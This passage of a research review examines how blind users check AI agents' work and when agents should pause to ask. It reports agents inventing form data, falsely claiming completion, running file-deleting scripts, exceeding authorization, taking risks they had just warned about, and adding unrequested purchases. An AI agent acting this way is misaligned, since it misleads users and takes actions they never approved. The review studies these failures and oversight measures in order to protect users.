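By contrast, an agent that gets stuck in a loop is probably easy to notice. One agent created a new Excel sheet, didn't recognize that it had finished, and kept adding more. Anyone listening would have heard the same action repeated and could have found the extra sheets afterwards.

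### What participants wanted to keep for themselves

In interviews after the three weeks, participants said they wanted the agent to involve them when a task was ambiguous, hard to verify or hard to undo. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," said a 68-year-old JAWS user. Participants were concerned about actions such as deleting content, modifying files and changing settings. They wanted to hear the agent's plan and be able to approve, change or stop it.

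Several participants sometimes wanted the agent to explain where they were in a program, what had changed after an action, or how to do the task themselves next time, instead of doing the whole task for them. These explanations would also help users check the agent's work, since someone who knows where to find the margin settings in Word is harder to mislead about them.

Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, which is sensible when they can't easily check its work. As a result, the logs measure the error rate (q in the previous section's rule) mainly for tasks with a small possible loss (L). They contain little about tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

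Some participants also stopped trying tasks that had gone wrong. After OLLA failed at advanced formatting in Word, they avoided similar tasks in OneNote. This probably raised the measured success rate, because they didn't give the agent commands that seemed likely to fail. Kodandaram and colleagues therefore present their rates as applying only to the tasks participants chose to try.

### An expert and a form with invented data

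In May 2026, Colazzo and Anzillotti, in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, observed one man using Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. He was a 31-year-old computer engineer, blind in one eye and with very little sight in the other, who normally worked with magnification and inverted colors. He had not used Comet before and spoke to it through its voice interface. His two tasks were to find and configure a product on a commercial website and to fill in a form on a public administration portal.

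Comet put invented data into the form without asking him to confirm it. On the commercial site, it chose for him without telling him about one of the available options. The second error resembles the sparkling water case, but the first is worse than anything in Peng and colleagues' count of ambiguous cases. A default date at least comes from the website, and a user may know to look out for it. Invented details on an official form can look just like real ones, and the user may be held responsible for them.

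Comet gave him no audible sign of what it was doing. During one long delay, he knew it was still running only because he could barely see the colored animation around the page and knew that such systems can be slow. A totally blind person could not have seen the animation, and someone with less technical knowledge might not have known to expect delays.

The engineer liked how fluently he could talk to Comet and remained optimistic about such browsers. His case shows that a product on sale in 2026 could do these things in front of an expert user and two researchers. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Colazzo and Anzillotti don't generalize from it.

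### How far to trust the logs

The three studies involved only thirteen people, although they recorded large numbers of commands. Kodandaram and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 49.8% to 55.3% for GPT-5's success rate, but they calculated it as if the 1,258 commands were independent. The commands came from eight people who often repeated themselves, so the success rate for a new user is considerably more uncertain than the interval suggests. The study also left out web applications, where most purchases take place, and people with low vision.

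Peng and colleagues' numbers are based on the judgments of two annotators, who labeled the first 100 queries together and then divided the rest. Their agreement was 0.94 on whether a task was complete and 0.82 on whether the request was ambiguous, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both scores are high, but the count of ambiguous cases is less certain. Nobody asked the participants, for each task, which flavor or flight they would have wanted.

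The annotators in both studies worked from screenshots, presumably by sight, and had the logs in front of them. This is a good way to establish what happened, but it doesn't show what the user could tell at the time. We can therefore use the logs to estimate q, the chance that a reported success is wrong, but not d, the chance that a blind user's check will find the error. OLLA's users could fill in a short survey about the outcome after each attempt. Comparing their answers with the annotators' labels would have given a rough value for d, but Kodandaram and colleagues used the surveys to guide their interviews instead.

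The logs record the commands people actually gave. Benchmark tests usually start from a carefully worded instruction and a known state of the computer, but participants in these studies asked for the "best chocolate" or left out the date of a flight. These vague or incomplete commands exposed errors that a test with complete instructions can't reveal.

### What newer agents would get right

All the models in the two larger studies are out of date. Newer ones are usually tested on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software in which a program checks the final result. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of early August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading agent at 90.2%. Newer models have come out since, including two from November that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at using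 computers.

Such scores may slightly understate how well agents perform. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% were marked wrongly, mostly because the scoring program had rejected a valid solution. If the same share of Claude Fable 5's failures were wrongly marked, its score would rise from 86% to about 88%. The study audited only failures, so it couldn't find runs wrongly marked as successes.

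OSWorld 2.0 has longer, more demanding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement from September gives a score of 72.6% with partial credit, at roughly 40 minutes per task. On a leaderboard kept by Steel, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. The agent Simular Sai scores 73.0% and 28.25% on the same two measures. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, so the entries can't be ranked exactly, but both agents score much lower without partial credit.

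In the OLLA results, GPT-5's score would rise from 52.5% to about 76% if it received credit for the steps it completed in partly finished tasks. Some of that extra credit would be for work on documents that the agent never saved. For a user who needed the PDF, a task with every step done except the last has still failed, and the failure may be harder to notice than if the agent had never started.

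A similar gap appears when researchers score individual steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Like other models, Claude Opus 5 still misplaces clicks and takes actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

More capable agents should avoid most of the execution failures in the field studies. Agents that score 86% on short desktop tasks will probably find Word's custom margins, keep track of both the font and the size, write the right spreadsheet formula and press Save far more often than GPT-5 did. But Qian finds that the remaining failures come more often from poor planning and poor checking of results than from errors in carrying out an action. An agent that doesn't check its results properly is also more likely to falsely report that it completed a task. So q should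 fall considerably on short tasks, but the agent's report remains weak evidence when it does fail.

Long tasks could be harder to check than those in the field studies. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study had four or five steps to review. Few people will listen to a running commentary for 40 minutes, so a user who hands over a task that long will usually come back to a finished result and a summary.

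Ambiguous requests don't go away as agents become more capable, because being better at using menus doesn't help an agent determine which flavor of sparkling water someone likes. If the agent in Peng and colleagues' study had carried out every task it reported as completed without execution failures, but still never asked a question, it would have been right in 302 of 484 cases (62%) by their strict count.

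A better agent could sometimes infer the answer from past orders or a calendar, and it could learn when a missing date matters enough to ask about. But even if it correctly guessed the user's usual flavor, the user still wouldn't know that another flavor had better ratings. Whether to mention that is a decision about how the agent should treat its user, and an agent can score 90% on OSWorld without ever having to make that decision.

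The invented form data falls somewhere in between. A more capable agent is more likely to find the user's real details if they are available. If they aren't, it has to leave the field blank or stop and ask, even though that means not finishing. Training can change this behavior quickly. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authorization when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when the company ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test didn't cover filling in forms, and a blind person submitting an official form still has good reason to read every field before the agent sends it.

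## Interviews and observed sessions: how blind people check AI output

Field logs show how often an agent's report is wrong, but finding out whether the user would have noticed requires watching people check. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, observed 12 blind screen reader users working on spreadsheets with an AI assistant. Each session lasted about two hours and took place over a video call with a shared screen. Participants used their own screen reader and whichever AI tool they preferred, most often ChatGPT.

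Some participants analyzed World Bank inflation figures for 162 countries from 2013 to 2023, which meant extracting numbers, finding trends and making a chart. The rest worked on a marksheet for 100 students. They had the AI write formulas and apply formatting, including conditional formatting, which colors a cell according to its value.

Every participant checked the output, but they missed roughly half of the errors in visual tasks, which produced 15 of the 18 errors the researchers observed. Some charts were missing, and others had wrong data points, a duplicated legend or content that ran off the edge. Conditional formatting was the wrong color or missing.

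For visual errors in these spreadsheets, this gives a first rough estimate of about 0.5 for d, the chance that a check finds an error. With only 15 errors, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The setting probably raised the estimate, since the tasks demanded accuracy and researchers were watching. But a wrong price or address on a checkout page is text, so a blind buyer who reads the page should catch it more often than a badly drawn chart.

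Perera and colleagues sorted the checks into five methods. They studied spreadsheets, not purchases, so the table below is an inference about how each method would work on the order for a ten-inch frying pan.

| Method | Cost to the user | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting with a screen reader | Minutes, and more if the details are on several pages | Wrong size, price or address; an order that isn't there | Details shown only in images; changes on pages the user doesn't open |
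| Asking the same AI again | Seconds | A detail that the agent left out of its report | A misreading that the agent repeats |
| Asking a different AI | Capturing the page and wording a question; a second company sees the page | A slip by the first agent; some visual details | Errors that both make; anything outside the screenshot |
| Asking a sighted person | Waiting, and some loss of privacy and independence | Visual details; problems the user didn't ask about | Options that the agent passed over on earlier pages |
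| Drawing on prior knowledge | Almost nothing | An implausible price or product | A plausible error |

### Inspecting the result with a screen reader

In the spreadsheets, participants sorted columns, searched with Find, read individual cells and filtered by color. The color filter lets a blind person check colors from the keyboard. For example, if a teacher wants every failing mark in red, filtering for red should leave only the failing students.

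After delegating a task, a user can look for the result where it should appear. Kodandaram and colleagues found that when blind users asked agents to copy a chart from Excel into Word, the agents often did only half the job, for instance copying the chart but never switching to Word. A user can discover this in a few keystrokes by opening the Word document and jumping to the next graphic. Checking that something exists is much easier than checking how it looks, though. If the agent pasted the chart with the right-hand side missing, the screen reader would still find a graphic there.

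A screen reader user can also miss an omission when the software describes only the text. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about phone apps that describe camera images. One participant used Microsoft's Seeing AI to read paper forms. The app read out each question without mentioning the blank for the answer, and it read the words next to a checkbox without mentioning the box.

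A properly coded web form is better in this respect, because the screen reader announces each field and whether a box is ticked. Reading the live form, if possible, is therefore the better way to check what an agent entered. A picture of the completed form has the same problem as a paper form.

### Asking the same AI again

Perera and colleagues' participants checked answers with quick follow-up questions, asking the model to explain its reasoning or show its code. Some started a new chat so that the earlier answer wouldn't influence the next one. Step-by-step reasoning helped ten of the 12 participants feel more confident, but screen readers often skipped the control that reveals it and went straight to the answer.

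Feeling more confident is useful only if the result is right. Code is stronger evidence than an explanation because a person who hears a formula read aloud can check for themselves which cells it covers. For a purchase, the closest equivalent would be to ask the agent for the exact text of the order page.

The wording of the question may matter too. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users of AI tools and gave them a sample photograph of a man with a dog. Be My AI, an image-description feature in the app Be My Eyes, called the animal a guide dog and a Rottweiler. One participant asked whether it was sure about the breed, and it confidently said yes. He then told it to prove that this was a guide dog, and it replied that it had assumed so because the man had a white cane. By analogy, asking an agent "What on the page shows that the order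 went through?" is probably better than asking "Did it go through?" One exchange is weak evidence, but the first question takes no extra effort to ask.

Repeated questions can also mislead a careful person. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 blind screen reader users and on records of a blind co-author's own use of AI. He had asked Be My AI to describe the control panel of a radiator. He then switched the buttons on and off several times and reworded his questions to see whether the answers changed to match. He learned that many details were wrong only when he later checked with his partner. For example, the app had described the power button as green when it had no light.

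He changed something himself, then checked whether the description changed. This was sound in principle, but the problem went unnoticed until someone else looked. One general reason, according to *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), is that an AI process that evaluates its own output may repeat the reasoning that led to the error.

### Asking a different AI

Nine of Perera and colleagues' 12 participants passed the result to another model, especially for visual tasks. They used Be My AI, Seeing AI and image-description features for JAWS and NVDA. These tools worked from screenshots, so they couldn't reveal errors in off-screen parts of the spreadsheet. Perera and colleagues recommend giving the tools the whole file.

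When two models agreed, participants sometimes became confident in a wrong answer, because models tend to fail in similar ways. These shared errors can make agreement much less informative. Suppose that 23% of an agent's reported successes are wrong, as in Peng and colleagues' field study, and that a second AI always agrees when the result is right. If it also accepts one in five of the wrong results, its agreement lowers the chance of an error from 23% to about 6%. If it accepts four in five, the chance only falls to 19%. The user hears the second AI agree in both cases and can't tell which applies. Measuring how often a second AI repeats an error requires controlled tests rather than interviews.

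Disagreement between apps is more informative, but it may leave the user stuck. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room, one app reported a clock and another a hat. The participant could conclude only that neither app was reliable on that point. Such a disagreement is still worth knowing about before an agent pays for a purchase, since the user can stop and look for better evidence.

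Moving material from one tool to another also takes work. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people for *More Than Just Access*. One was a JAWS user who could listen to an AI's answer but couldn't find it again to copy it. Each additional service also receives whatever is on the page, which at a checkout includes the buyer's name and address.

The second opinion can come from a tool other than a language model. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study scanned letters from college with a separate portable scanner as well as with Seeing AI. *Vibe Visualizing* suggests placing summary figures, computed directly from the source data, next to an AI-made chart. For a blind spreadsheet user, a text total computed by Excel would be a good check on one reported by ChatGPT.

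### Asking a sighted person

All but one of Perera and colleagues' participants said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work. Other studies found the same preference when mistakes could be serious. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants wanted sighted confirmation, or answers from several AI tools, for medication labels and medical reports. Dey and colleagues' participants preferred a human for financial and medical matters and for information they needed to get around safely.

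Blind people often check AI output casually, by asking someone nearby. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asks the driver who picks them up what color their shirt is, to see whether the app was right. Another participant, who works at a school, found it odd when Be My AI described a vending machine in the staff room, and asked a colleague who had just opened the door. Such questions take a few seconds if someone is there. At home late in the evening, with a shopping cart about to expire, a user may have to call a relative or a paid service instead.

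Dey and colleagues argue that a family member's mistakes are usually visible and correctable, since the family member can look again or admit to being unsure. This somewhat overstates how easy the mistakes are to catch, because family members can also misread a date with complete confidence. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study were skeptical of human help too, and often compared it with other sources.

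Privacy concerns vary with the person and the subject. Some people would rather show a personal document to an AI than to someone they know, while others worry about what the company keeps. A participant in Dey and colleagues' study had been wary of photographing cards but now did it more often, because "convenience kind of wins." People can also get help in ways that reveal less. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study had their father explain where to point the camera on a utility bill so that the app would read the amount due without capturing the account number.

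Some people value independence enough to skip checking AI output. Adnin and Das report that even participants who doubted AI in general tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions, partly because they valued not having to ask anyone.

A sighted helper may also notice things that the user didn't think to ask about. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) compares two recordings of the same blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket. She first searched with a voice agent that had access to her phone's camera, and a few moments later with an experienced sighted assistant on the phone. The sighted assistant started or redirected parts of the search in response to what came into view, but the agent never took the initiative in this way.

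This compares two selected fragments with one blind participant, and Rudaz and colleagues present its lessons as specific to this case. It also concerns a blanket, not a screen. But the difference would matter for a purchase. A person asked to read out the total on a checkout page might well mention an insurance charge just above it, whereas an agent that only answers questions would give just the total. Developers could build agents that volunteer more, but Rudaz and colleagues caution that such an agent also imposes a judgment about what deserves the user's attention, and a blind user can't easily tell what it left out.

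A helper who sees only the last page can miss things too. A relative looking at the cart, for example, wouldn't have learned that the sparkling water came in other flavors.

### Prior knowledge and the other senses

Blind people can catch many errors using what they already know. Alharbi and colleagues' participants knew that a web address ending in "dot corn" must end in "dot com", and one knew that a familiar bar didn't sell the tequilas Be My AI named there. Participants also used touch and hearing. When an app suggested that a frozen item was an ice pop, one participant could feel through the wrapping that it was corn on the cob. Others told cans apart by shaking them or recognized a shirt by its fabric.

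Users can't inspect a product by touch on a checkout page, but they can draw on what they already know. Someone who has bought pans before will be suspicious of one for $140. Users also know their own details, so those who read the fields on an official form can easily recognize invented data. One participant in Adnin and Das's study asked ChatGPT to update his résumé and found that it had changed his name to Chris.

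Plausible errors are difficult to catch. Seeing AI gave one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants a due date of October 1 for some paperwork, but the date in the document was 10/01, meaning January 10. October 1 sounds like a reasonable due date, so hearing the sentence again wouldn't reveal the error. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), nine participants found some errors hard to identify, including one who said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

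People also tend to turn to AI where they know least. Dey and colleagues point out that blind users have the weakest basis for judging an answer when independent judgment matters most. An agent is most attractive on an unfamiliar website, where the user has little idea of the normal delivery charge or which boxes the site ticks in advance. Better agents will probably make fewer absurd mistakes, so a larger share of their mistakes will sound reasonable.

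### Deciding whether to check

Adnin and Das identify four factors that influence whether blind people check an AI's answer. The first is context, since people check more in medical, financial or professional matters than in personal ones. The second is the stakes. When someone is cooking, for example, an allergen on a label deserves more care than the heating time. The third is verifiability, or how easily they can check the answer, and the fourth is believability, or how convincing the answer sounds.

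These factors fit fairly well with the rule that a check is worthwhile when q × d × L > c. Context and stakes determine L, the loss from an unnoticed error. Verifiability covers both d and c, the effort of checking. People use believability to estimate q, the chance that the answer is wrong, and they are likely to misjudge it because an answer can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

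Adnin and Das found several examples of this. Participants found detailed image descriptions more trustworthy than short ones. One participant saw references to a journal in an answer and concluded that she didn't need to check the facts, although AI tools often cite sources that don't support what they say. Some participants estimated that ChatGPT's high-level answers were 90% accurate, and one said 99.999%. Participants also tended to blame themselves for the AI's errors. When Be My AI mixed up which hand held the cane and which held the leash, one participant wondered whether uploading the photo had reversed it, which it hadn't.

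In Perera and colleagues' sessions, participants were more willing to trust tools with accessible interfaces and a good reputation, and one admitted to agreeing with the AI even when its data was wrong. This creates a problem for designers. An agent that works smoothly with a screen reader is easier to check, which should lead to more checks, but users may check less if the smooth experience also makes the agent's reports more believable.

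People probably check less in daily life than they did while Perera and colleagues watched. Adnin and Das's participants described letting errors go in personal matters. In *Vibe Visualizing*, novices making charts with conversational AI tried to verify data only three times in 60 sessions. That study wasn't about blindness and involved different tasks, so the contrast with Perera and colleagues' sessions doesn't prove that blind people are more careful. Years of dealing with unreliable tools may well have made them so, but Perera's participants may also have taken more care than usual because they were being observed for two hours on work where accuracy was critical.

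Rudaz and colleagues cite a two-week diary study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an AI app for visual descriptions. As their trust grew, they began using it for high-stakes matters such as medical records, even though its output was still sometimes wrong.

Interviews are good evidence of which methods people use and why, but not of error rates, because people can only describe the errors they eventually discovered. Observers who know the correct answer can count missed errors, but the count depends on the tasks they set. A study that gives blind users a chart to check will find more missed errors than one that gives them a column of numbers.

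### Messages sent in the user's name

Dey and colleagues' participants considered drafting an email a low-stakes task, suitable for AI. That is reasonable as long as the AI only drafts, because the user still reads the text, corrects it and presses Send. Dey and colleagues didn't study agents that send messages themselves. When an agent does so, the task is no longer clearly low-stakes. The agent may choose the wrong recipient or attach the wrong file, and a reply to a landlord that agrees to a moving date could have consequences the user never intended.

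Dey and colleagues see a weakness in relying on AI for small matters and on people for large ones, because users have to know beforehand which is which. This is especially hard with messages, since a single sentence can make a routine reply important.

The text of a message is well suited to checking by screen reader because it is usually short and the user knows what it was meant to convey. Many of Adnin and Das's participants already revised AI drafts to remove overused words and make them sound like their own. One avoided AI for emails because the editing was "actually more work" than writing them. An agent that sends a message without showing the draft saves the user that work, but the recipient will still assume the words are the user's. The user can read the message in the sent folder afterward but can no longer change it.

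### Supervising a coding agent

Programmers have already partly moved from doing the work to supervising it. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) followed 16 blind and low-vision programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that can write and edit code. Participants completed a tutorial and a programming task, gave their first impressions, and then worked with AI for two weeks before the researchers spoke to them again.

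Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the study, has published some of the programmers' comments. One programmer liked to discuss a plan or ask for explanations in Copilot's Ask mode before letting it handle any files. Another had asked Copilot in ordinary language to undo an operation, and it did. A blind developer wanted sound effects to signal changes, because too many text prompts made the code harder to understand.

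Talking through the plan first should work just as well with a GUI agent. Asking it to undo something will work less well, because most purchases and messages are harder to reverse than an edit to a file.

Code is also easier for a blind programmer to check because it is text and can be run to see whether it works. Version control software can list every line that changed, whoever changed it, whereas an online shop offers no such list for a customer's account.

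## Experiments on when an agent should stop and ask

If an agent asks for a missing travel date before searching for flights, the user doesn't have to catch a wrong date afterward. But every question takes time, and people who get too many start saying yes without thinking. Peng and colleagues designed Morae to stop only where the user has a real choice to make. It extends TaxyAI, the browser agent from their field study, and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

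### How Morae decides to pause

At each step, the model receives the user's command, the current page and a history of its earlier actions. It first identifies the critical actions in its plan, meaning those that apply the user's stated wishes or bring up details the user would need to choose. When someone wants the cheapest sparkling water, sorting by price is critical because ties for the lowest price only show up after sorting.

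The model then writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products fit equally well, whether the site has filled in a default, whether "best" could mean more than one thing, and whether a date or quantity is missing. It answers each question with "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed". At step i, the indicator A(i) is 1 if any answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. A second indicator, I(i), is 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice and 0 otherwise.

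The decision rule combines them:

- If critical actions remain, carry them out.
- If A(i) = 1 and I(i) = 1, pause and ask the user.
- If A(i) = 1 and I(i) = 0, gather more details.
- If A(i) = 0, go on with the next planned action.

When Morae pauses, it generates a small form with a heading for each decision and ordinary controls such as radio buttons and text fields. It also tells the user which defaults the site has set.

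Because the same model writes and answers the questions, Morae can't ask the user about a choice the model hasn't identified. Morae also treats an answer of "unanswerable" as a reason to continue. For example, if the model can't determine whether a fare is refundable, that question leaves A(i) at 0. A more cautious design would look for more information or ask the user.

### One flight booking, step by step

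In an example from Peng and colleagues, a user wants the fastest flight between two cities but gives no dates, ticket type or travel class. For a flight from San Francisco to Austin, the rule might work like this (the page details are invented):

| Step | What the page shows | A(i) | I(i) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty search form | – | – | Enters the two cities, a critical action |
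| 2 | A default date, "round trip", and a closed menu for the class | 1 | 0 | Opens the menu to read the options |
| 3 | All the defaults and options | 1 | 1 | Pauses and asks for the dates, ticket type and class |
| 4 | The user's answers in the form | 0 | – | Runs the search |
| 5 | Flights in the site's own order | – | – | Sorts them by duration, a critical action |
| 6 | Two equally fast flights at different prices | 1 | 1 | Pauses and asks which one the user prefers |

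If the agent stopped at step 5 without sorting, the user would have to listen to flights that sorting would have ruled out. If it searched before asking at step 3, it would compare flights on a date nobody had chosen.

Few tasks in the field data needed a second round of questions like the one at step 6, so it is unclear how well Morae would handle a long booking with a hotel, a rental car and several travelers.

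### The test on 256 tasks

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 128 ambiguous tasks from the field study and 128 tasks that needed no pause. They had used the other 54 ambiguous tasks to develop it. An ambiguous task counted as a success only if the agent paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked. A task that needed no pause counted as a success if the agent completed every step without stopping. Each method attempted every task three times.

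In the table, recall is roughly the share of necessary pauses the agent made, and precision is the share of its pauses that were correct.

| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Success overall | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when unsure, with three examples | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% | 18.6% | 60.0% |
| Questions written once, at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 40.8% | 30.2% |
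| New questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 57.9% | 32.6% |
| Morae: new questions at every step, plus planning | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% | 69.8% | 59.7% |
| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 59.1% | 58.7% |

Planning made a large difference. Without it, an agent that questioned itself at every step often stopped before it had done enough for the user to choose. An agent given only a general instruction to pause rarely paused.

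Morae's overall lead over Operator is 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 256 tasks. Its advantage on ambiguous tasks is more convincing, but it did worse on the 128 clear tasks, where no pause was needed. If each clear task was counted under only one outcome, the published rates imply that Morae stopped needlessly in about 49 of them and Operator in about 28. Morae failed without pausing in about 22, compared with 29 for Operator. So Morae's lower score on clear tasks came from extra interruptions, and it was no worse at carrying out the tasks.

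Which agent scores higher overall also depends on how often people give ambiguous tasks. At these rates, Morae scores higher only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, 182 of the 484 tasks reported as completed (38%) were ambiguous. With that mix, Operator would score 53.7% and Morae 52.6%.

The success rate gives needless and missed pauses equal weight. A needless pause takes a blind user a few seconds and they know it happened, but after a missed pause they may never learn that they had a choice. By that reasoning, Morae's extra pauses are the better kind of mistake, provided users don't start ignoring them.

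### Ten users, three agents

Ten blind or low-vision people, none of whom had been in the field study, then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI in two-hour video sessions. The nine tasks came from the technical test and used Target's website, Google Calendar and Google Docs. One task was to add the highest-rated beer to the cart.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
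| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Seconds per task | 129 | 87 | 56 |

Morae and TaxyAI ran on the same model, so the gain over TaxyAI came from Morae's design. Participants spent about 43 seconds more on each task with Morae than with Operator, but they completed more tasks. If the times are averages over all nine tasks, participants spent 212 seconds per completed task with Morae and 200 with Operator. By that measure, the extra choices added very little time.

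Peng and colleagues also measured how much participants' choices varied, using entropy, which is zero when everyone gets the same option. Morae scored 1.58, Operator 0.86 and TaxyAI 0.22. Morae's higher score is consistent with people following their own tastes, but an agent that picked at random would also score high, so the number of choices that matched participants' preferences is better evidence.

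Even that count is hard to interpret, because whole-number counts from ten people can't average 4.03. The researchers must have given partial credit or averaged in some other way, but they don't explain their method. Judging by the completion figures, participants also repeated the same tasks with different agents. Someone who had learned about the tied products from Morae could have mentioned a preference to the next agent. Peng and colleagues varied the order of the agents, which balances this effect across them but doesn't remove it.

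The Morae paper compared times, completed tasks and matching choices using tests that account for the same people trying each agent. It compared ratings using tests meant for separate groups, and some of those results look inconsistent. With ten ratings for each agent, the test statistic would be about 50 if there were no difference. The paper reports values of 55 and 64 for Morae against Operator on usefulness and confidence, but calls both differences significant. The average ratings do favor Morae, 6.5 to 5.6 out of 7 for usefulness, and all ten participants preferred it. Participants may have been kinder to Morae because it was the researchers' own system.

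### Agents that press on regardless

Morae was built to stop and ask, whereas the BLIND-ACT benchmark measures how often ordinary agents continue when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The benchmark's name refers to "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing a goal without regard to whether it is safe, feasible or sensible, and not to blind users.

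The benchmark has 90 desktop tasks. In 30 of them, the request is ambiguous. One task is to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted all the files. In other tasks, they made up email addresses and transfer amounts, or overlooked subscriptions the site had preselected. Another 30 requests are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. The remaining 30 become harmful only in context, for example when a file the agent has to post contains a threat.

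An AI judge recorded whether the agent intended to take the unwanted action and whether it did. On average across nine models, agents showed the intention in 74.0% of ambiguous tasks and completed the action in 42.6%. For contradictory or impossible requests, the figures were 87.4% and 28.9%. Completion was lower partly because nearly half of those tasks can't be completed.

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behavior, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also out of date.

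A prompt telling the agent to reflect before each step helped some models a great deal. Across all 90 BLIND-ACT tasks, Claude Opus 4's rate of unwanted intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. In the Morae test, a simple instruction to pause helped GPT-4o very little. Stronger models may follow such instructions better. But every BLIND-ACT task has something wrong with it, so an agent that stopped at everything would get a perfect score. Because BLIND-ACT has no clear requests like those in the Morae test, it can't show whether the more cautious agents would also interrupt people unnecessarily.

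Some agents described a risk correctly, recommended a safer option and then took the risky one anyway. A blind user following the agent's commentary would hear the warning and reasonably assume that the agent had acted on it.

### Approving without reading

Developers often have agents ask permission before acting, but this protects users only if they consider the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

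In a more telling experiment from the same article, 1,053 paid testers each received a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own money or data. Still, the fall in refusals suggests that repeated prompts made the testers less attentive.

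Other studies of people who use agents for technical work had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

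People may approve more often because they have learned that the agent is reliable. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) considers this explanation for reviewers who approved more and more of the code that AI agents wrote. The reviewers also left 28% fewer comments over the same period, which fits better with reduced effort, although the study can't rule out justified trust.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

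| | Participants approved every action | An AI check chose which actions to ask about | Participants set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. For example, 88% of them agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers might welcome. But about a third approved the insurance, the private messages and the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

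### Plans, single steps and risky steps

No experiment here compares approving a plan, approving each step and approving only risky steps under the same conditions, but there is some evidence on each.

People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. A plan gives users something to disagree with, while a single command may mean little out of context. But a user who approves a plan to "find a ten-inch frying pan and order it" hasn't yet heard the price or the seller.

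In Yan's experiment, asking users to approve every step blocked the most unrequested actions, though many still got through. Letting an AI check decide when to ask cut the number of prompts by almost half and blocked only slightly fewer of these actions. However, the check in the experiment flagged all seven unrequested actions, and a real one might miss some.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this kind of risk-based screening as the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security. The paper, published in May, found no product using it. Claude Code's automatic mode, the default for most individual users since August, comes close. It lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. When a command is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user.

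For the frying pan, a sensible approach would be for the agent to briefly restate the request at the start, ask questions when several products fit, and confirm once before ordering.

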